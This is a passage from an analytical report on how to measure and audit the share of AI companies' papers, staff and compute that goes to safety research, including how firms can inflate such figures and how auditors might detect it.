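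This seems fair, but outsiders can't tell how conservative the estimate is. Counting all mixed work as safety research would give a safety share of 8% if that work took another 2% of R&D compute, but 26% if it took another 20%. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a separate figure for mixed work, which would reveal very little about the work itself.

Safety's share of *all* of Anthropic's compute must be lower than 6%. Gan reports that, according to the registration statement, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If R&D took 73% of all compute, the safety share would be about 4.4%. If R&D took 60%, its share of compute spending in Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, the safety share would be 3.6%. These conversions are rough because they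 apply shares of spending to a figure for compute, but the results are close to the 4% in Dean and Larsen's example.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes, and that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down AI development.

Press reports quote a 12% figure alongside the 6%, but its meaning is unclear. EconoTimes describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 describes it as safety's share within AI-driven research. Only the second would be a safety share, so the figure is best not used until its meaning is clear.

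OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published comparable figures. Epoch AI estimates the total compute that five leading developers use, including these two, and other estimates that Gan cites put R&D at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. But outsiders have no way to estimate how much compute goes to safety research, because safety and capabilities experiments can run on the same chips in the same building, and a company's purchases don't show how it divides compute between them.

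Companies sometimes share sensitive data after a rival has done so. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in response to similar data from OpenAI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. Exchanging figures on safety compute would be at least as useful for judging the companies' priorities.

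### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it publicly pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Soon after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, and that the team's total compute budget had never come close to 20%.

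A more recent report, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, summarizes an 18-month New Yorker investigation and says that the team received only 1–2% of compute.

It is surprisingly hard to say how far this fell short, because the pledge could mean several things. One person told Fortune that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for four years, according to Quartz. The words "to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, which was 103,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. Steady growth from there to the 1.7 million of 2025 would mean about 420,000 in 2024. Here is what three versions of the pledge would have required:

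| Version of the pledge | H100-equivalents in 2024 | Share of 2024 compute | Share of 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current compute each year | 84,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of 2023 compute each year | 20,600 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 5% of 2023 compute each year | 5,150 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

If the team had 1–2% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, the company clearly broke the first two versions of the pledge but may have kept the third. By 2025, it could have kept even the second version with 1.2% of its compute. The table counts only chips already in use as "secured". If OpenAI also meant chips it had ordered but not yet received, it promised considerably more.

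The pledge was also vague about who would use the compute. Fortune describes it as a commitment to the Superalignment team, while Gan describes it as a commitment to the problem of aligning superintelligence. Under Gan's reading, OpenAI could have counted relevant work by other teams, perhaps including some research on human feedback. And since the pledge ran for four years, the company could have said in 2024 that it planned to provide most of the compute later.

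None of this explains why OpenAI's leaders kept turning down the team's requests. Anonymous sources may have their own grievances, but several told Fortune the same story, and it matches Jan Leike's public complaint about resources. This is good evidence that the team got much less than it expected. Whether it also shows that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge depends on what those terms were.

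A pledge that outsiders could check would state the amount, the unit, the period and the kind of work that counts. For example, OpenAI could have promised the Superalignment team an average of at least 20,000 H100-equivalents for its research in every quarter. Researchers on the team would then have known within three months whether the company was keeping its promise.

### Spending on safety

Spending on safety research is hard to measure because company accounts don't usually have a line for it. They sort spending by what the company bought or by broad functions such as R&D, and safety research is spread across several of these categories. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference compute, and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs. A safety researcher's salary is included in staff and other costs, while the cost of the chips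 they use is mostly in R&D compute. Even these totals are uncertain because they come from second-hand reports of the company's finances.

We can make a rough estimate by applying a safety share to each category. If safety took 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025, as it did in the July 2026 snapshot, that compute cost $246 million. Olson counted safety staff at four labs and found that they made up 3.4% of the workforce, and 3.4% of the $2.9 billion is another $99 million. The total is about $345 million, or 3.6% of Anthropic's expenses. The staff share is the weaker assumption, because Anthropic may well employ proportionally more safety researchers than the other three labs.

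The figure for 2026 is probably much higher. If R&D takes 60–73% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, which runs at $40 billion a year, and safety takes 6% of R&D spending, the company was spending $1.4–1.8 billion a year on safety compute by the third quarter. This estimate assumes that one week is typical and that every GPU-hour costs about the same, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

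Philanthropic spending is smaller, but outsiders can trace it more easily because many funders publish their grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $51 million in 2024, of which about $44 million (86%) went to AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through Coefficient Giving, have given far more over the years. One figure for their AI safety grants is $336 million, or 12% of all their giving. This is probably out of date, since their total giving now exceeds $4 billion, and 12% of that would be more than $480 million.

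Grant totals aren't the same as spending on research, because they can also include training programs, policy work and conferences. A measurer shouldn't add them to an estimate based on staff, since many grants pay the salaries of people the estimate already counts. The measurer should also leave out investments entirely. Tallinn led an early funding round for Anthropic, and concern about safety motivated many of the company's first investors, but their money also paid for capabilities research.

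Comparing grants with company spending dollar for dollar is also misleading. By the rough estimate for 2026, Anthropic spends $44 million on safety compute about every ten days. The same amount would pay 200 researchers $220,000 each for a year.

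## Combining the measures for one organization

Counting one company's papers, staff and compute will produce several safety shares that don't match. An invented company, for example, has 4,000 staff, 1,000 of them in research. It has 120 researchers who work on safety full time and 60 who spend half their time on it, which makes 120 + 60 × 0.5 = 150 FTE. It publishes 100 papers in a year; 40 are about safety, and 20 of those are mixed work. It uses 68 units of R&D compute, 4 of them for safety, and counts all mixed work as capabilities research in its compute figures.

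| Measure | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 150 / 4,000 | 3.75% |
| Research staff | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| Papers, with mixed work as safety | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Papers, with mixed work as capabilities | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| R&D compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |

### Choosing a figure for each question

For comparing two companies' research priorities, the share of research staff who work on safety is better than the share of all staff who do, because hiring salespeople doesn't change the first share. The share of compute used for safety research is the best guide to what the company gives up for safety, and the papers show how much of its safety research other people can read and use.

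An average of the figures for all staff, research staff, papers and compute is not a share of any one quantity. It comes to about 16%, or 11% with the stricter share of papers.

### Finding out why the figures differ

The measurer should first check that all the figures treat mixed work the same way. Here they don't, because the compute share leaves out mixed work, while the staff shares include it if the safety researchers do it. The author lists of the 20 mixed papers will show whether they do.

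Suppose the safety researchers wrote all 20, and mixed work takes half their time and another 4 units of compute. The shares are then:

| | Mixed work as safety | Mixed work as capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 15% | 7.5% |
| R&D compute | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Papers | 40% | 20% |

Most of the gap between staff and compute has disappeared. But safety's share of papers is still more than two and a half times its share of research staff, which suggests selective publication. The safety researchers publish 40 papers, or 0.27 per FTE, while the other 850 FTE publish 60, or 0.07 per FTE.

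The company may be holding back capabilities findings, or capabilities projects may be larger, with more people working toward each paper. To tell which, the measurer needs to know how many projects each group finished. If the safety researchers finished 50 and the other researchers 283, both groups finished about one project for every three people, but the company published 80% of the safety projects and only 21% of the others. If the other researchers finished only 75, the company published 80% of both groups' projects and did not publish selectively.

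Now suppose capabilities researchers wrote the mixed papers. Then the 15% of research staff who work on safety did none of the mixed work, so their share of staff should be compared with 20% of papers and 5.9% of R&D compute. There is little sign of selective publication, but safety researchers use only about a third as much compute per person as their colleagues. They may be doing work that needs little compute, such as theory or small experiments on finished models. Or the company may be refusing them chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team.

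Records of compute requests would help here. If the safety teams asked for 4.2 units and got 4, they probably didn't need many more. If they asked for 10 and got 4, while other teams asked for 70 and got 64, the company was rationing safety research in particular. Requests are imperfect evidence, because a team that expects a refusal may stop asking. The share of the 64 units that went to a few big training runs also matters, since those runs raise the average per person for capabilities researchers without giving most of them more chips for their own experiments.

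### The AI Safety Index

Another way to combine measures is to show experts all the evidence and ask them to grade the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses this method. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and from a survey that five of them answered, then arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

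Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within a domain. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and its overall score is the average of the six domains. The last column shows how many safety papers the institute listed for each company from 2023 to May 2026:

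| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | 4 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | 0 |

The scores are more informative than the letters. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

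Safety research counts for only a small part of these grades. It is one of four indicators of existential safety, along with the company's strategy, its monitoring of AI systems it uses internally, and its support for outside researchers. If the reviewers weighted the four equally, research would make up 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4%, of the overall score. The reviewers had no formula for turning papers into grades, and Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ despite their different totals. Still, according to the Future of Life Institute, the top three companies, none of which had an explicit safety strategy, scored above the rest in existential safety only because of their research records and support for outside researchers.

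In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke calls the Index a much better version of that study. The Index is better for judging a company as a whole, but it can't replace a safety share because its paper counts have no denominator. The Future of Life Institute also asked companies how many full-time-equivalent technical staff worked on their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Z.ai has no papers on the institute's list, so a count of papers would have missed this team.

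The companies have answers to some of the reviewers' criticisms. The reviewers thought that payments from developers limited the independence of outside testers. In the survey, Google DeepMind said that its payments never depend on the testers' conclusions, and OpenAI said that it doesn't consider free model access for testers to be a financial incentive. The reviewers also criticized four companies for weakening their promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive.

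Some critics object that an overall grade can hide serious concerns. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, also faces questions about a reported link between its AI and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work, but in an average, good grades for transparency can offset a very serious concern elsewhere.

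eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The Future of Life Institute itself concedes that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. None of the three companies with an F returned the survey, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators.

### Why two raters disagree

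A second rater could reach quite different grades from much of the same evidence. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examines this problem in ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. It compares six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99.

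Raters can disagree because they cover different subjects (scope), because they use different data on the same subject (measurement), or because they have different views of how important each subject is (weight). Suppose two raters score the invented company relative to an average company, whose score is zero:

| | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
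| Safety research | +2.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Testing before release | +0.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
| Whistleblower protection | −1.0 | 0.2 | Not covered | None |
| Overall | +0.8 | | −0.1 | |

Rater A judges safety research by papers and rater B by compute. Their overall scores differ by 0.9. Only rater A covers whistleblowers, so scope contributes −1.0 × 0.2 = −0.2 to the difference. To isolate the effect of measurement, we give both raters the average of their weights, which is 0.5 for research and 0.4 for testing. Measurement then contributes 0.5 × (2.0 + 0.5) = 1.25. The difference in weights contributes the remaining −0.15. The choice between papers and compute would therefore produce a larger difference by itself, and scope and weights slightly reduce it.

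Berg and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real ratings. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated the weight each agency gave each category, and worked out how much measurement, scope, and weights contributed to the differences across all 924 companies. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38%, and weights for only 6%. The proportions varied a lot between pairs of agencies. Scope explained 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which have the same owner, while measurement explained 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv. With an alternative method, scope was as important as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

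Raters of AI companies face the same choices, though they may not disagree in the same proportions. For example, one of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another rater could easily leave this out of its scope.

Even a count of safety papers depends heavily on the method used. The Future of Life Institute lists 46 papers for Anthropic and 28 for OpenAI, while the 2026 conference tracker includes 51 with an Anthropic author and 74 with an OpenAI author. The lists cover different years and sources and use different definitions of safety, so both sets of counts could be accurate.

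Changing the Index's weights would have less effect on the order of the leading companies. If existential safety counted for half of the total and the other five domains for a tenth each, the published letter grades would give Anthropic a score of about 2.05, OpenAI 1.78, Google DeepMind 1.57 and Meta 0.63. All four scores would be lower, but the companies would stay in the same order.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. After they allowed for the company and the category, this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialize in particular companies, so their general opinion of a company affects every score they give it. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score if the company leaves the relevant question unanswered.

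The Index's reviewers grade named companies, so their general opinions of a company could affect its grades. Missing information could also affect grades, because the Future of Life Institute gave no points for parts of a whistleblowing policy on which it found no information. Averaging several ratings won't necessarily remove such errors, because they aren't random. Having each reviewer grade a single indicator for all nine companies might reduce the influence of general opinions.

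Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose requiring every ESG rater to use the same method. Doing so would remove most of the disagreement, but it would also make an imperfect measure permanent and discourage improvements. They think the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise. It seems better to standardize what companies disclose, as the 2022 study recommends, and leave raters free to interpret it.

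### What a published figure should state

Standard disclosure can start with a single safety share. Anyone who publishes one should state at least the following, shown here for the invented company's compute:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Research meant to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse |
| Total | All R&D compute (68 units), excluding customer service and idle chips |
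| Period | January 1 to December 31 |
| Source | The company's logs of every job on its chips |
| Mixed work | Counted as capabilities; counting it as safety would add 4 units |
| Error | 5–7%, estimated by reclassifying a random sample of jobs |
| Who checked it | An outside auditor checked the total, but not the classification |

The last line is worth including because Stanford HAI reports that leading labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm developers' results. If nobody outside the company has checked a figure, the company should say so.

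## How organizations can game the measures

A company can fill in every row of such a statement honestly and still publish a misleading figure if its staff have reason to want a high one. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in the 1970s, but it applies to any count that people can influence. Companies with more safety papers usually do more safety research, because there is little other reason to write safety papers. Once legal compliance or a favorable headline depends on the count, companies have another reason to write them, and they can raise the count without doing more research.

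Some gaming is deliberate misreporting, as when an executive publishes a figure they know is false. But a company's reported safety share can also rise without anyone lying. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of R&D compute, 50 on work that is clearly safety research and 150 on borderline projects. Its reviewers count a fifth of the borderline compute as safety, which gives a safety share of 8%. The company then sets a target of 10%. Team leaders start to emphasize the safety benefits of their projects, and reviewers give them the benefit of the doubt a little more often. A third of the borderline compute now counts as safety, which raises the share to 10% even though the projects haven't changed.

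Dean and Larsen call this "Goodharting". They think it could lead organizations, without explicit deception, into the two abuses that worry them most: using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work. Penalties for lying would do little to prevent it, since the people involved believe what they write.

### Papers

The most obvious way to publish more safety papers is to split one project into several papers. If a company finishes 10 safety projects and 90 others and writes one paper on each, 10% of its papers are on safety. If its safety teams write three papers on each of their projects instead, the company publishes 30 safety papers out of 120, or 25%. Papers from a split project tend to share authors, models and datasets, cite one another, and appear within a few months of each other. A measurer who finds such a cluster can count it as one project, though a testing tool and the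 findings made with it may well deserve separate papers.

Adding safety wording to a title or abstract is even easier. A paper on getting models to follow long instructions can open with a sentence about the dangers of systems that ignore them. Finke's comparison of three companies sorted work by title, and the 2026 conference tracker used titles and abstracts, so a few words could change either result.

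A paper may have been relabeled as safety research if its abstract mentions safety but its experiments measure only accuracy or speed. To check for this, a measurer can classify a sample of papers twice, first from the abstracts and then from the methods and results alone. If the labels disagree for 5 of 50 papers one year and 15 of 50 the next, the wording has probably changed more than the research. A company can also present a more capable model's higher benchmark score as a safety advance, which the correlation test of Ren and colleagues can help expose.

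### Staff

A company can increase its safety headcount by changing job titles. For example, a company with 3,000 employees, 90 of them in safety research, can raise the safety share from 3% to 5% by renaming 60 of its 100 product testers "safety researchers". The testing team will shrink by 60 in the same period, the company will hire hardly anyone, and the renamed staff will keep the same managers and produce the same kind of work.

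Organizations can also inflate their safety headcount by counting part-time work. A company that credits each of 1,000 engineers with spending 5% of their time on safety adds 50 FTE. Real working time varies a lot between people, so a round percentage applied to a whole department is probably a guess or a policy. An evaluator could check the figure by asking a few of the engineers what they did in those two hours a week.

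Changing titles can be reasonable, since some testers do research that their old titles didn't reflect. The company should then recalculate its earlier figures under the new titles. If 55 of those testers were already doing the same work a year ago, the recalculated figures will show almost no growth.

### Compute

A company that has promised a fixed share of its compute to safety may not have enough good experiments to use it all. It can fill the gap by using larger models than the experiments need, or by repeating experiments for no scientific reason. The company then reports its compute accurately, but the extra runs are useless. Signs of this include a burst of jobs at the end of each reporting period, runs whose results nobody opens, and a steep rise in GPU-hours per finding. None of these is conclusive, because careful researchers also repeat experiments to check whether a result was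 luck.

An organization can report a higher safety share without using any more compute on safety if it chooses a favorable week. Suppose the safety teams use 4 units every week, while all other R&D uses 96 units during a large training run and 36 between runs. The safety share is then 4% in a week during the run and 10% in a week after it. Reporting at irregular intervals, or announcing the period only afterwards, is a reason for suspicion. There is no particular reason to think Anthropic picked its week in July 2026 for a high share, but outsiders can't check. Fixing the dates in advance, or letting an auditor pick them at random, would remove the doubt.

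Moving capabilities work to outside suppliers is more serious because it shrinks the denominator of the safety share, which is the company's total R&D compute. AI Futures Project describes how a supplier could generate artificial training data, or the practice attempts a model learns from, and send back the graded results. The work still improves the developer's models, but the GPU-hours appear in the supplier's records. Lifland adds that a company could do some of its research with other companies' publicly available models. If a company uses 100 units of R&D compute, 6 of them on safety, and moves 40 units of capabilities work outside, its safety share rises from 6% to 10%.

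Large payments for data or for access to other companies' models can reveal that a company is outsourcing work to keep its compute out of the total. So can training data that no job in the company's own logs produced. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customer traffic, which could serve the same purpose. These conditions are strict, and companies often have ordinary commercial reasons to use suppliers. A measurer who only wants an accurate safety share could allow outside work and add its compute to the total.

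### Definitions

An organization can raise all of these figures at once by relabelling mixed work. For example, if it reclassifies a project on making coding agents more reliable from capabilities to safety, the project's papers, staff and GPU-hours all count towards safety research.

Organizations can even reinterpret a public promise more broadly. In a letter after its 20% compute pledge, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety and denied that it had ever promised the compute to the Superalignment team. The pledge was vague, so this may not have been dishonest. But far more of a company's work counts as "AI safety" than as aligning superintelligence, which makes 20% much easier to reach.

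A measurer can detect changes in what a company counts as safety research by having the company's reviewers classify the same 50 past projects each year, without seeing the earlier labels. If they labeled 10 of the projects safety research the first time and 16 this year, their standard has changed. AI Futures Project suggests having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by building the findings of its safety research into its leading models. A large gain suggests that the work was at least partly capabilities research.

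### A tax cut for research in China

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI companies relabel other work as safety research. Economists have measured relabeling in ordinary research and development, where governments have long given tax breaks to companies that report enough of it. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence, using the tax records of about 300,000 Chinese manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011.

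Under a program called InnoCom, a firm that spent a large enough share of its sales revenue on R&D could pay income tax at 15% instead of the standard 25%. It also had to apply, pass a special audit, and meet looser conditions, such as employing enough graduates. The required share of R&D depended on the firm's size:

| Annual sales (yuan) | R&D required, as a share of sales | Rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, as a share of sales |
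|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50–200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

Suppose a firm has sales of 1,000 million yuan and profits of 100 million. It spends 23 million on R&D but needs 30 million to qualify for a tax cut. If it reclassifies 7 million of travel and office costs as R&D, its tax bill falls from 25 million to 15 million, even though it does no more research than before.

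Chen and colleagues first plotted how many firms reported each level of R&D. Without the tax cut, the curve should have been smooth. Instead, firms bunched at 3%, 4% and 6%, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Before 2008, when the threshold was 5% for everyone, firms bunched at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low taxes, started bunching at 3% only after a reform removed that advantage. It is hard to think of an explanation other than the tax cut.

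Bunching doesn't prove relabelling, because a firm could also reach the threshold by doing more research. Chen and colleagues could separate the two because Chinese accounting treats R&D as a subcategory of administrative expenses. If firms were relabelling, their other administrative expenses should drop just where reported R&D reached the threshold, and they did. For large firms, the drop equalled 26% of the R&D they needed to qualify. There was no such drop at the thresholds for other size groups.

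The researchers then built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They fitted it to the data for large firms, which do more than 80% of the R&D. On average, relabelled costs made up 24.2% of reported R&D. The share was 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. In the model, only firms that raise their reported R&D to reach the threshold have a reason to relabel, so the average doesn't apply to all Chinese research.

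The median firm that complied with the program also increased its true R&D, by 16.4%. The program therefore got much of the research it paid for, but a government that trusted the reported figures would have overestimated how much.

The estimate is uncertain because firms chose whether to take part, so the size of the drop at the threshold isn't a clean causal effect. Some firms may really have cut office costs to pay for research, or looked more carefully for research spending they had previously failed to record. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and most of the results barely changed. But the 24.2% comes from a model, whereas the bunching and the drop are visible in the raw data.

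### How far the comparison carries

Like the Chinese rule, a required safety share would set a threshold for a ratio, and a company could plausibly meet it by renaming work from a neighboring category. Measurers should look for evidence of renaming in that category. If the safety share of an AI company's compute rises from 5% to 10% while model testing falls from 8% to 3%, the extra safety research was probably called testing before.

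Relabeling is probably easier in AI, because an experiment on human feedback can reasonably count as either safety research or other research, whereas a travel bill is not research under any sensible definition. But the Chinese firms stood to save a lot of money, while a company that publishes its safety share today gains little more than good publicity. Because of these differences, subtracting 24% from an AI company's figure would not reliably give its true share.

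The statistical method won't transfer directly either, because there are far too few leading AI companies to show bunching on a chart. Frequent reports from one company might serve instead. If a company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety and reported between 25.0% and 25.3% every two weeks for a year, it would clearly be aiming for the threshold. It could be shifting chips to safety work or relabeling other work as safety, and only its records for neighboring categories would show which.

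Two of the study's other results seem likely to carry over. Chen and colleagues found that slight overstatements of R&D cost firms little, but larger ones quickly cost much more, so small exaggerations are more likely than invented research departments. They also found that firms with poor opportunities for real research relabelled more. An AI company with few good safety projects and a large quota would be in the same position.

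### Why simple disclosure would fail under pressure

The Chinese model also predicts that firms relabel more when the reward is larger. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled fraction by almost ten percentage points. Dean and Larsen expect something similar with compute, and argue that their basic disclosure procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. A company that is only reporting its compute use loses little by counting an ambiguous job as capabilities research, but under a cap on that research, each GPU-hour it can label as something else gives it another hour to improve its models.

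Their diagram of the procedure marks seven points of attack. Five concern whether the log completely and accurately records what ran on the chips. The other two, outside compute and misclassification, can make the published breakdown misleading even if the log is accurate. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which covers agreements between countries such as the United States and China, likewise predicts that checking only aggregates, such as the split between training and inference, won't be enough.

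In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims about AI models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with them. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The claims concerned the models' performance, safety and reliability, not compute, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to check a claim published without supporting evidence.

### What an audit would check

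An auditor can find compute that is missing from a company's log by comparing the log with records kept by others. In China, the tax authority kept the invoices that firms exchanged with their suppliers, which made it hard for firms to invent expenses. This is partly why Chen and colleagues expected firms to relabel real costs instead. Auditors could check AI companies' logs against records of chip deliveries, cloud bills and electricity use in the same way. If a company has paid for 100,000 chips and its log covers 90,000, it has to account for the other 10,000.

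A random sample of projects weighted by compute, like the 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's proposal, helps check whether a company has classified its projects correctly. If 10% of the supposedly non-capabilities compute really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. The chance falls to 79% if the share is 5%, and to 45% if it is 2%. Splitting a disguised project into many small ones doesn't help the company hide it, because the pieces together use as much compute as the whole.

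Reviewers may draw a disguised project and fail to recognize it. If 10% of projects are disguised and reviewers recognize only half of those they draw, the chance of catching at least one falls from 96% to 79%. The auditor should therefore choose the sample, using a log that the company can no longer edit, and should read the code and talk to the researchers instead of relying on the company's one-paragraph description.

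An auditor can trace workloads to find out how a project's results were used, and so what the project was for. The links and datasets recorded in Dean and Larsen's log let the auditor start from a finished model and work backwards. If a dataset from a "safety" project was used to train the next commercial model, the project was probably mixed work. If a dataset has no origin in the log, the company bought it, made it before the log began, or made it on chips the auditor hasn't seen.

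Some conduct leaves few traces, so Dean and Larsen also want companies to state that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities work in these ways. A statement such as "We bought no AI-generated training data this quarter" leaves less room for interpretation than a percentage, and an executive who signs it can be held to it. Penalties must also be large enough to deter false statements. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes at its recent rate. AI Futures Project thinks that, with harsh enough penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

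Strict enforcement can also deter safety research. If a company could face a large fine for labeling a project safety research when it might not qualify, its lawyers might prefer that the company not start the project. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls for accounting rules that reduce gaming without discouraging companies from managing risks responsibly.

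### What the 6% assumes

The estimate that audits could keep the error to about 6% assumes that companies and auditors have added stronger measures to the basic disclosure. It also rests on argument rather than a trial audit. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

To keep the error that small, the auditor would have to find nearly all of the company's chips, including those it rents or uses through suppliers. The parties would also need to agree on what counts as capabilities research. If two honest experts draw that line differently and put a company's share at 20% and 30%, an audit can't bring their estimates within six points of each other.

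Even if the estimate is right, an error of six percentage points could hide a large shortfall in safety research. After the slowdown in Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 20% of all compute, down from 66%, and non-capabilities R&D takes 11%. If the whole error is capabilities research disguised as non-capabilities R&D, the true figures are 26% and 5%. The company has still slowed down a great deal, but more than half of its reported non-capabilities R&D is actually capabilities research.

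### Self-checking and secrecy

One reply is that even an imperfect disclosure makes a company examine itself. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who have to sign a figure will order their own checks to make sure it isn't false. This seems right for careless mistakes, and for a team that hides its work from the leadership. Directors may well discover that nobody had added up the compute their safety teams used. Such checks won't help much if the executives intend to deceive, and they will only partly prevent drift, because an internal reviewer who shares the company's view of its work will find the labels reasonable.

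More thorough audits put more of a company's secrets at risk. A log of every job, with its owner, code and datasets, shows nearly all of a company's research and would be valuable to a spy or competitor. Each auditor with an employee's access could also leak it or lose a password. Companies could instead publish the code and results of their safety research, which would make them easy to inspect, but AI Futures Project warns that companies might then keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, making the research less useful.

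Technology may eventually let an auditor verify a workload without seeing its contents. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools for verifying an international agreement aren't ready to deploy. Until they are, auditors can work on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, but the public then has to trust the auditors.

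Auditors can also limit what they see by asking for more only when something looks wrong. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends this for agreements between countries. Inspections won't deter cheating if a country can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every software bug as a violation. The two sides should therefore test the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. An AI company might first disclose the totals and invoices, then the log entries for one suspicious week, and finally the code itself.

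## Using the measures in rules and public oversight

Most of what the public knows about safety resources at AI companies comes from figures the companies chose to publish. A government could require companies to publish such figures, give outsiders the right to check them, or set a minimum for them. Each step gives companies more reason to inflate their figures, so each also needs stronger checks.

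### Voluntary disclosure

In August 2026, AI Futures Project suggested that companies publish how they divide their compute, but thought companies were unlikely to do so unilaterally because it isn't in their competitive interest. Anthropic published its 6% figure for safety on September 17, according to EconoTimes. This shows that companies have some incentive to publish, though one week's figure from one company doesn't refute the prediction.

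*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one incentive for companies to be open. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many people join the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. A safety share could have the same effect if researchers with several job offers compared the figures. But they can compare only the companies that publish one, and a company with a low share has a strong incentive not to.

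### What the laws require

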